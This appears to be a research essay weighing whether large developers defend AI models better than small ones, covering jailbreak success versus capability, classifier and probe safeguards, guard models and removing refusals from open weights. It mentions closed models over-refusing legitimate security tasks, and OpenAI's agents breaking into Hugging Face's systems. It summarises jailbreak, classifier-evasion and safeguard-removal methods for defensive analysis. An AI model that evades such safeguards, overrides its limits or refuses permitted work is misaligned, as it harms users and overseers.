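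The system around the main model probably accounts for some of the result. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests, and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI credits the increase to new training techniques for robustness. Astra is also more capable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of capability, but OpenAI doesn't seem to be relying on capability alone.

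### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger relationship between capability and vulnerability than the competitions showed. With the four unusually robust early Llama models excluded, capability explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable models were to the researchers' strongest attacks. Their formula predicts an attack's success from the capability gap between the attacking model and its target.

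Let a be the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro and t the target's, both as fractions of 1. The capability gap is

G = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

and the study's median curve for the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds, S, is

ln(S / (1 − S)) = 1.73 × G − 0.79

The logarithms turn scores between 0 and 1 into a scale with no upper or lower limit, on which moving from 90% to 95% is a larger change than moving from 50% to 55%. When the two models are equally capable, G is 0 and S is about 31%.

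On this curve, developers with more capable models do have a scale advantage against this type of attacker. If attackers can use a model that scores 80%, they would succeed on about 27% of requests against a leading model that scores 82%, and on about 54% against a small developer's model that scores 70%.

This advantage lasts only until attackers get a better model. If the best model available to attackers improves from 62% to 80%, the predicted success rate against a target at 82% rises from 7% to 27%. Attackers can use open-weight models, which UK AISI put four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. On this account, a closed developer has a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to worry about rivals publishing strong weights. Under the same curve, a host gains only limited protection by serving the best open-weight model, because an attacker can download the same model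 and start with no gap.

Capability explains 83% of the variation here and 10% in the competition, probably partly because the studies covered different ranges of models. Panfilov and colleagues included models with as few as a billion parameters, while the competitions compared models that were all fairly capable. The type of attacker matters too. Their four automated methods had up to 25 attempts at each request, whereas people in a competition learn from one success and apply it elsewhere. Many of the more capable targets were also newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety. However, the curve predicted the results for closed Google and OpenAI models that were not used to fit it, which supports it.

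Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast how human attackers will fare. They assume that a human expert would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, which implies a success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. AISI's experts were still breaking frontier systems within hours in 2026. This doesn't clearly refute the forecast, which covers limited attempts at single requests, because AISI's staff can spend a day looking for one jailbreak that works on everything. But a determined expert needs only one such jailbreak, so the forecast is little reassurance about the misuse that governments worry about most.

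### Paying for longer reasoning

Developers can also use more computing power when a model is running, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that this made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models more robust to several types of attack. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, allowing each between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

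Longer reasoning helped when the model had a clear rule to apply. Wu and colleagues told the models to ignore instructions found in the data, and the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75% as its reasoning got longer. More reasoning made almost no difference when the user made a harmful request. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every reasoning length. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are often ambiguous, and point out that the OpenAI researchers had also seen little benefit on them.

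Later evidence on whether reasoning helps agents resist attack is mixed. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their own competition, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it, even though some of the attacks had originally targeted the reasoning version.

The benefit of longer reasoning can reverse if attackers can read the reasoning. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something it shouldn't. The chance of at least one leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000. Wu and colleagues found this pattern when they judged a 14-billion-parameter model by its reasoning instead of its final answer. Its robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% at the shortest reasoning length to below 20% at the longest. Not every unwanted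 phrase in the reasoning does harm, but leaking a password there does.

A host can hide a model's reasoning from its customers, while someone who runs the weights privately sees all of it, so the advantage comes partly from hosting and has little to do with scale. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of each request, so a firm with few customers pays little in total. Small open models also gained from longer reasoning.

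### Could a smaller firm make the same effort?

The tests of deployed systems suggest that investment explains products' robustness better than model size does. That weakens premise 1 as literally stated, but only large companies may be able to afford that investment.

Some of the costs are moderate. OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours in automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but the figure excludes salaries, outside testers and the cost of building the safeguards. Announcing its results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI attributes the best safeguards to more than a year of steady investment and argues that other developers can now copy defences that are already public. Developers who copy them should be able to avoid some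 of the expensive mistakes.

Some measures cost almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable by adding explicit warnings to the models' instructions. The side effects varied, and one model completed noticeably fewer of its ordinary tasks.

A little evidence also suggests that smaller companies can keep up with much larger ones. In the 2025 competition, one widely applicable attack worked on 45% to 58% of the target behaviours for three Gemini models, but on 33% for Command-R, made by the far smaller Cohere. A single attack is weak evidence, and 33% is still a poor result.

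Information about successful attacks may be harder to get than computing power. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the successful attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes the full collection. The public got 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which had worked on any closed model. Other developers can ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark, but that is less useful than training on the attacks. AISI describes its partners in testing safeguards as the top AI companies. A newcomer without such access has to find its own weaknesses or pay someone else to find them.

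The newcomer also faces attacks developed against stronger defences. The 44 benchmark attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition, while none of the attacks taken from the Qwen model worked on Opus. Sharing attack data more widely would therefore help small developers most and take little computing power, but attackers could use the same data to do harm. None of these tests included a small closed developer known to have spent as much on defence as Anthropic or OpenAI, so the argument that one could match them relies on what the individual components of a defence cost.

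## What classifiers and small guard models can do, and at what cost

Premise 2 is that a developer can't make up for a weakly defended model by putting cheap defences around it. The best evidence against this is that Anthropic, in about a year, cut the compute needed to run its classifiers from almost a quarter of the protected model's compute to roughly 1%. The remaining expense is mostly the fixed cost of building and testing the classifiers, only some of which a small developer can avoid.

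### How a classifier screens traffic

A classifier of this kind scores a conversation by how likely it is to be harmful. The host chooses a threshold and refuses the request, or stops the answer partway through, when the score exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a small error rate can block many harmless requests. If the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would refuse 38,000 more each day.

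In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured that increase for Anthropic's system of January 2025. The system had an input classifier, which read the request, and an output classifier, which read the answer token by token as the model wrote it. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allowed explaining the properties of household chemicals but not purifying restricted chemicals. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers varied these examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and fine-tuned language models to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. If a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

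The system's best-known test result and its overhead figures come from different versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. The overhead figures are for a later version built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Sharma and colleagues tested only with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model on its own, and added 23.7% to inference compute, the computing power used to run the model rather than to train it. When Anthropic announced the next version, it reported that participants in a bounty programme had eventually found one universal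 jailbreak.

### From a quarter of the compute to about 1%

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploited the separation between the two classifiers by scattering a request through harmless material, or by getting the model to answer in terms that only make sense next to the question. Anthropic therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers as well.

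The next step was a two-stage cascade. A small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier can afford many false alarms, since each one costs only some extra compute. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

C = c + e

where c is the cost of the small classifier and e is the share of traffic it passes on. Anthropic's small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so C was roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Over three quarters of that was the small classifier, which made it the obvious thing to replace.

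Anthropic replaced it with a probe. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so c falls almost to zero. In the finished system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, so C was about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. For exchanges the probe passes on, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the larger classifier's (45%).

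Training a probe to work this well took some care. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens. They also focused training on the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it wouldn't learn to flag the harmless text that often opens a harmful conversation.

| System | Compute, with separate classifiers = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
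|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the compute the old classifiers used, not of the compute used by the model they protect. Anthropic estimates that running the new system on Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to the model's compute. This fits the earlier numbers, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, although the old system in the table isn't exactly the one that added 23.7%.

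The percentage also depends on the size of the protected model, because a guard uses the same compute per token whatever model it protects. If a guard with 4 billion parameters reads 5.5% of the traffic of a model with 27 billion, it adds 0.055 × 4/27, or about 0.8%, to the compute. If the protected model also has 4 billion parameters, the same guard adds 5.5%. A guard therefore increases compute by a larger percentage for a developer of small models, though that developer's total compute is much smaller.

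The evidence that the system became cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it became more robust. A high-risk vulnerability in the table is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found 13 of these in the old system, 2 in the exchange classifier, 5 in the cascade and 1 in the final system. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 on average in the 198,000 attempts on the final system, and one or none about 12% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. The protected model, the test questions and the bounty rules also changed along the way. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Still, a system that costs 3.5% as much as its predecessor shows no sign of being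 weaker, which is what matters for premise 2.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system refused 0.05% of requests. This was far below the January 2025 rate of 0.38%, but slightly above the rates for the exchange classifier and the cascade.

### What a probe costs to run

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost of a probe with Google's open-weight model Gemma 3, in the version with 27 billion parameters. They give it 46 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token. A linear probe on all layers does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so it needs

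2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Other models have more or wider layers, but doubling either the number of layers or their width would only halve that ratio. The protected model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token.

Google's researchers came to a similar estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026). They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best ones were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain seemed to produce fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Google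 has since put probes of this kind into Gemini.

Operation counts don't show how much a probe slows a busy service. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this for Beam, an open-weight model from their company, Reflection AI. Their probe has only 350,000 parameters, while Beam uses 23 billion for each token. When the probe shared the four chips that ran Beam, the service produced 4.8% less text with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the service holds back each token until the probe has scored it. Moving the probe to a fifth chip reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but output per chip then fell by about a fifth. A host should probably budget a few percent of its serving costs for a probe, which is much more than the operation counts imply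 but still cheap.

### Can a weak guard follow a strong model?

Some evidence supports UK AISI's warning that a weak guard may be unable to follow a more capable model's conversations. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports tests of guards of different sizes on translated requests. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters caught significantly fewer attacks after translation. At 12 billion and above, the only significant changes were increases in false alarms, which annoy users but don't let attackers through. This is only a tendency, since several small guards also blocked too much.

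Kramár and colleagues found a related weakness when they hid requests for cyberattacks in very long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three models they used as judges, missed 55% of these requests. Flash missed 6% and the larger Pro missed 13%, so more capability helped only up to a point.

Probes offer a way around the problem because they read the strong model's own activations. If the model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, some trace of the decoded meaning should appear in its activations, where even a tiny classifier might find it. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the separate Haiku 4.5 classifier and better than a classifier a third of that size. The probe and the Haiku classifier worked better together than either did alone, and their mistakes tended to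 overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

The results for Beam suggest that a very small probe can match a large general-purpose model on the one subject it has trained for. Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's thresholds so that it would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, reading the text as a separate monitor, caught 72.7%. But the probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%), and it had trained on over a million passages labelled by the same procedure that supplied the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The two were nearly level at judging whether a conversation contained any harm, at 94.1% and 92.6%. Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare.

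Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar input, however. When Kramár and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on short prompts, it missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones. A better design, also trained without long prompts, missed only 3%. But when another language model rewrote harmful requests as innocent-looking stories, it missed 42%, twice as many as Flash. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. In the replay of attacks on Beam, the probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had never had a chance to adapt to it.

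Open weights make defence easier in one respect, because anyone who runs the model can read its activations. A company that uses a closed model through the developer's service can't read them, so it has to rely on the developer's probes or pay for a separate guard. Turing Post reports that Beam's weights became available in October 2026 under a licence that permits commercial use, and Alfano and colleagues explain how to run the probe in two widely used serving programs. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a free software library that lets a host, who need not be the developer, attach probes to a running model and stop a request before the next token. Alfano and colleagues also cite work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which trained cyber monitors for another company's model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.

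A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so a host that offers fifty models needs fifty probes. But the labelled conversations, which are the expensive part, can be reused for other models. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on activations collected by running recorded conversations through Beam, and some of those conversations came from other models. Several hosts could therefore share one labelled collection and each train probes for their own models.

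### How much size matters in open guards

A host can download a finished guard model instead of training one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of these, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, on 1,445 harmful and harmless prompts. In two families, the smaller guard was more accurate. Google's ShieldGemma was right 62.4% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. Meta's Llama Guard 3 was right 59.9% of the time with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion.

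The Llama Guard result doesn't mean much, because the smaller version blocked more prompts of every kind, including 36% of harmless ones, compared with 3% for the larger version. The ShieldGemma comparison is more informative because both versions let through about 95% of harmless prompts. The smaller one caught 45% of harmful prompts and the larger one 32%, so neither is good enough to rely on.

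All the guards did worse on 145 new prompts, most of which hid a harmful aim in a plausible professional request. The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on the new ones. The smaller ShieldGemma also lost its lead, scoring 27.6% against 29.7%. The new set is small, and Young designed it to be difficult. But a guard that has mostly learned to recognise published attacks would show this pattern, and public test scores could badly mislead buyers who use them to compare guards.

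Better training seems to help more than extra parameters. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several forms, such as a long conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions, then trained guards to judge each case the same way in every form. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe cases a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. ATBench consists of agent logs. In the other two tests, guards judge whether something breaks a policy supplied with the case.

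| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard, 4 billion | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| UniGuard, 8 billion | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Making UniGuard 13 times larger raised its score by at most one point on any test, while the new training added between 18 and 60 points over the guard it started from. GPT-5.2 was clearly better on only one of the three tests. However, the tests measure how well a guard handles unfamiliar formats and include no deliberate attempts to fool it, and a score of 66 still means many errors.

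Two other studies suggest the same. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that six open guard models often changed their verdict when an answer was reworded without changing its meaning, and that larger versions weren't consistently more stable. Further training on paraphrases, with no new human labels, reduced the variation in scores by about 58%. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small classifiers to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. These roughly matched it on adversarial text, and one needed about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor. Llama Guard did better on more straightforward prompts, and the study did not cover jailbreak detection.

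So size matters less for guards than premise 2 requires, at least for recognising ordinary harmful content. This doesn't show that a small open guard can withstand weeks of expert attack. Of the systems discussed here, only Anthropic's has been tested this way, and its larger classifier comes from a commercial model that outsiders can't download.

### What a small developer can buy, borrow or share

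The cost of running a classifier grows with traffic, so a small developer with few customers pays little. The cost of building and testing one is mostly fixed. Suppose building and testing cost $2 million, and running the classifier adds 1% to the bill for serving the model. A company with a serving bill of $1 billion would pay $12 million in the first year, or 1.2% of the bill. A company with a bill of $10 million would pay $2.1 million, or 21%. If the smaller company could reuse enough existing work to cut the fixed cost to $300,000, its total would fall to $400,000, or 4%.

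Much of what a developer needs to build a guard model is free. A developer can start from an open guard model and use free serving software. The developer also needs a strong model that will write harmful examples without refusing. Anthropic has its own, but Pham and colleagues used an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Public datasets can supply many of the examples. Cruz Filho and colleagues assembled about 97,000 prompts this way, roughly 75,000 of them under licences that allow commercial use.

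Developers can pay for testing. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system, which would cost about $174,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. But Anthropic built several earlier systems first, and testing the January 2025 prototype alone took an estimated 4,720 hours, or $472,000 at the same rate. A newcomer can skip some of this work by starting from the published design, although Sharma and colleagues left out certain details for security reasons. The newcomer would still have to test its own version, because a design that works for Anthropic may fail with different data or a weaker classifier.

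Real traffic is harder to get. More than half of the 52,000 conversations used to train the probe for Beam came from deployment. These were also harder to classify, with the probe catching 73% of the harmful ones at the stricter of two settings, compared with 92% in the synthetic data. A newcomer without users has to invent its examples or buy them. Reflection AI bought some of its examples from Gray Swan and Handshake. A public collection may be good enough for measuring false alarms. Anthropic set two of its systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, and they refused 0.07% and 0.04% of real requests.

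Reflection AI shows that a developer outside the top few can build a good probe, but it isn't a small company. FutureSearch estimates that the company spends roughly $150 million a month on rented computing power, and ranks Beam 11th of 12 open-weight models on a general capability index. Among smaller projects, UniGuard and the Llama Guard imitations used public data and modest models, but weren't tested against determined attackers.

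Even well-funded developers would probably gain from pooling their data, since Alfano and colleagues found that their probe kept improving up to about a million labelled passages, with no clear sign of levelling off. But each developer has a commercial reason to keep its data private.

### Only where a host runs them

Cheap classifiers reduce the scale advantage but leave most of the hosting advantage intact. Each host of an open-weight model decides whether to screen its users, and some may choose not to, either to save trouble or to attract customers who dislike refusals. A law could require commercial hosts to run classifiers, and cost would be a weak excuse for not complying, but people could still run the weights privately without a classifier.

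## Safeguards after the weights are released

When someone runs a downloaded model without a classifier, the only safeguards are those in the weights. Premise 3 is that those safeguards won't last. This is well established for refusal training, which is cheap to remove, and developers haven't found a way to make removing it much harder. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, though a paper from October 2026 casts doubt on the best evidence for it. But in some of the worst test results for open-weight models in 2026, the problem was instead that developers had never built the safeguards.

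### Why refusals are cheap to remove

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, before developers train it to refuse. Reflection pretrained the open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, and safety examples made up 1.6% of the data in one later stage of fine-tuning (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Safety training changes when a model gives an answer but mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. An attacker therefore doesn't have to teach the model about pathogens or software flaws. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, give this as the reason a small fine-tuning run, or a single type of edit to the weights, can remove the refusals.

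In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the refusals from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200. More recent studies tend to report a small number of training steps instead of a dollar cost. Proud and Fram, who work at Reflection, trained six copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse questions about made-up film directors, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Eight steps of fine-tuning, the smallest amount they measured, cut the refusal rate to 20% or less in all six.

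The largest open-weight models cost more to modify than smaller ones, but perhaps by less than their size suggests. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, a third as many as the Llama model, so each training example takes less compute. But Beam needs more memory, which means renting a server with several expensive chips. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that at the frontier this concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. The Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework together.

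Tse and colleagues also point out that a single altered copy can reach many users. Removing the safeguards is a fixed cost for attackers, much as building them is for developers. If removal cost $10,000 and a thousand people downloaded the result, that would be $10 per user. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. So the cost of removing a new model's safeguards matters mainly until someone has paid it and shared the result.

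Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens them. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model for customer service may therefore have to test and repair safeguards it did not intend to change.

### Safeguards that nobody built

Several outside tests in 2026 found that open-weight models readily helped with dangerous tasks. The testers didn't tamper with the models, so the results show how much protection the developers had put in but give little evidence of how easily someone could remove it.

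UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or from carrying out offensive operations. However, Kimi K3 was less dangerous than the most capable American models because it was worse at these attacks. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps with their filters switched off. Kimi K3 didn't run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

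The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are less uniform. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. However, it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit but stated no such purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

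SaferAI, a non-profit, got a starker result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in SaferAI's tests GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete its cyber test. The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference between SaferAI's cyber result and CAISI's. GLM-5.2 had apparently learned to recognise a declared bad intention, which an attacker can leave out.

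Comparing open-weight and closed models this way confuses the model with the system around it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where no host's filter could intervene, but tested the American models' safeguards with their filters on. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It tested seven closed and three open-weight models on 430 software vulnerabilities, with three separate tasks for each vulnerability: explaining the flaw, demonstrating it, and turning it into a working exploit. Five of the closed models refused every demonstration and exploit task, while the three open-weight models refused five, ten and none of the 1,290 tasks.

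The provider's content filters, or an automatic switch to another model, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Saebo and colleagues stopped each run when a filter intervened, so the model itself might also have refused. Still, the result suggests that a large part of the gap between closed and open-weight models comes from how the models are hosted. MiMo V2.6 Pro, the open-weight model with ten refusals, was hosted by a company whose filter produced all ten.

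The model that refused nothing was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, but any safeguards it added in that time led to no refusals in this test.

Developers may have a commercial reason to leave such safeguards out, since a model that rarely refuses is a better product for some customers. The five strictest closed models also refused between 28% and 62% of the tasks that Saebo and colleagues classed as safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face with its defence, so it turned to open-weight models.

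An open-weight developer can build in more refusals. On Reflection's own test, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and still answered 81.5% of harmless ones. A law or a large buyer could probably get other open-weight developers to do the same without driving them out of the market. Premise 3 concerns what happens when someone then tries to remove the refusals.

### Training a model to resist tampering

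Researchers have tried to make models keep refusing harmful requests even when an attacker has the weights. One method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that it still refuses afterwards. Another makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, so the attacker should end up with a useless model.

Both methods defend against fine-tuning, but attackers have other options. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that well-known attacks without fine-tuning raised the rate at which models protected by these methods complied with harmful requests, from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%. The protected models also tended to follow ordinary instructions less well.

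Proud and Fram hardened three of their six film-director models against direct edits to the weights. After such an edit, these three still refused 89% to almost 100% of the time, while the three with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. But eight steps of fine-tuning overcame the refusals of all six models.

Adversarial training against jailbreaks has the same weakness, but when a new attack works, an open-weight developer can't patch the copies already downloaded. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think the practical goal is to make the attacker's job sufficiently laborious.

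### Removing knowledge after training

If refusals can be removed because the model still contains the underlying knowledge, a developer could try unlearning, which means removing that knowledge. This would be useful to a company that finds in testing, after an expensive training run, that its model contains too much information about one subject.

Proud and Fram tested whether existing unlearning methods could remove a chosen capability, keep it removed under attack, and leave neighbouring skills intact. No method did all three. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the capabilities were harmless stand-ins such as geography and Perl programming.

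The Perl experiments show how the requirements conflict. When Proud and Fram edited every layer of the model, its ability to write working Perl declined slowly at first and then collapsed. In one run, the share of problems it solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. In three of five later runs, the model lost too much skill in another language, Bash, before its Perl had declined far enough. When they edited only a single layer, they could stop in all five runs without excessive damage elsewhere, but each of these models regained at least half of its lost performance after training on only eight examples.

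Unlearning can also look more successful than it is. In eight runs on geography, one method cut the models' accuracy at completing factual statements to between 47% and 60%. When Proud and Fram asked whether each possible answer was correct, yes or no, the models favoured the right one every time. A regulator who tested only statement completion could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The edits also damaged other abilities more than the researchers' limit allowed.

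Proud and Fram conclude that a developer can't currently justify releasing a model on the basis of unlearning alone. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because they work for a company that publishes its weights and would benefit if unlearning worked. Larger models may behave differently, but relying on that would be risky.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without material related to biological threats. A keyword check that needed little compute flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then examined those more closely, similar to the cascade that Anthropic developed for live traffic.

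The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier protections added after pretraining. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or the model found it with a search tool.

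Filtering training data doesn't work against every danger. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, review evidence that it works for broad areas of science but not for some narrow scientific topics or for simple tendencies such as rudeness. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss models had little effect. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also discarded many harmless documents. It is still unknown whether filtering could remove a model's ability to attack software without removing its ability to defend it. This is a serious limitation because the outside tests of Kimi K3 and the GLM models raised more concern about cyberattacks than about anything else.

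### A cheap change that undoes the advantage

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the filtered models resisted fine-tuning because they lacked knowledge. Two models can give identical answers and still learn at very different speeds.

A toy example shows how. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, so that its output depends only on the product uv. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then give exactly the same output. But a step of ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the other one, so for small steps the product changes in proportion to

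u² + v²

This is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and about 100 for the pair (10, 0.1). The model with unequal weights learns about fifty times as fast, although both models give the same outputs.

Rosati and colleagues made a similar change to the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. The change took one pass over some of the weights and required no training or data. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The table gives results from three runs of each version.

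| Model | Median steps to 60% accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

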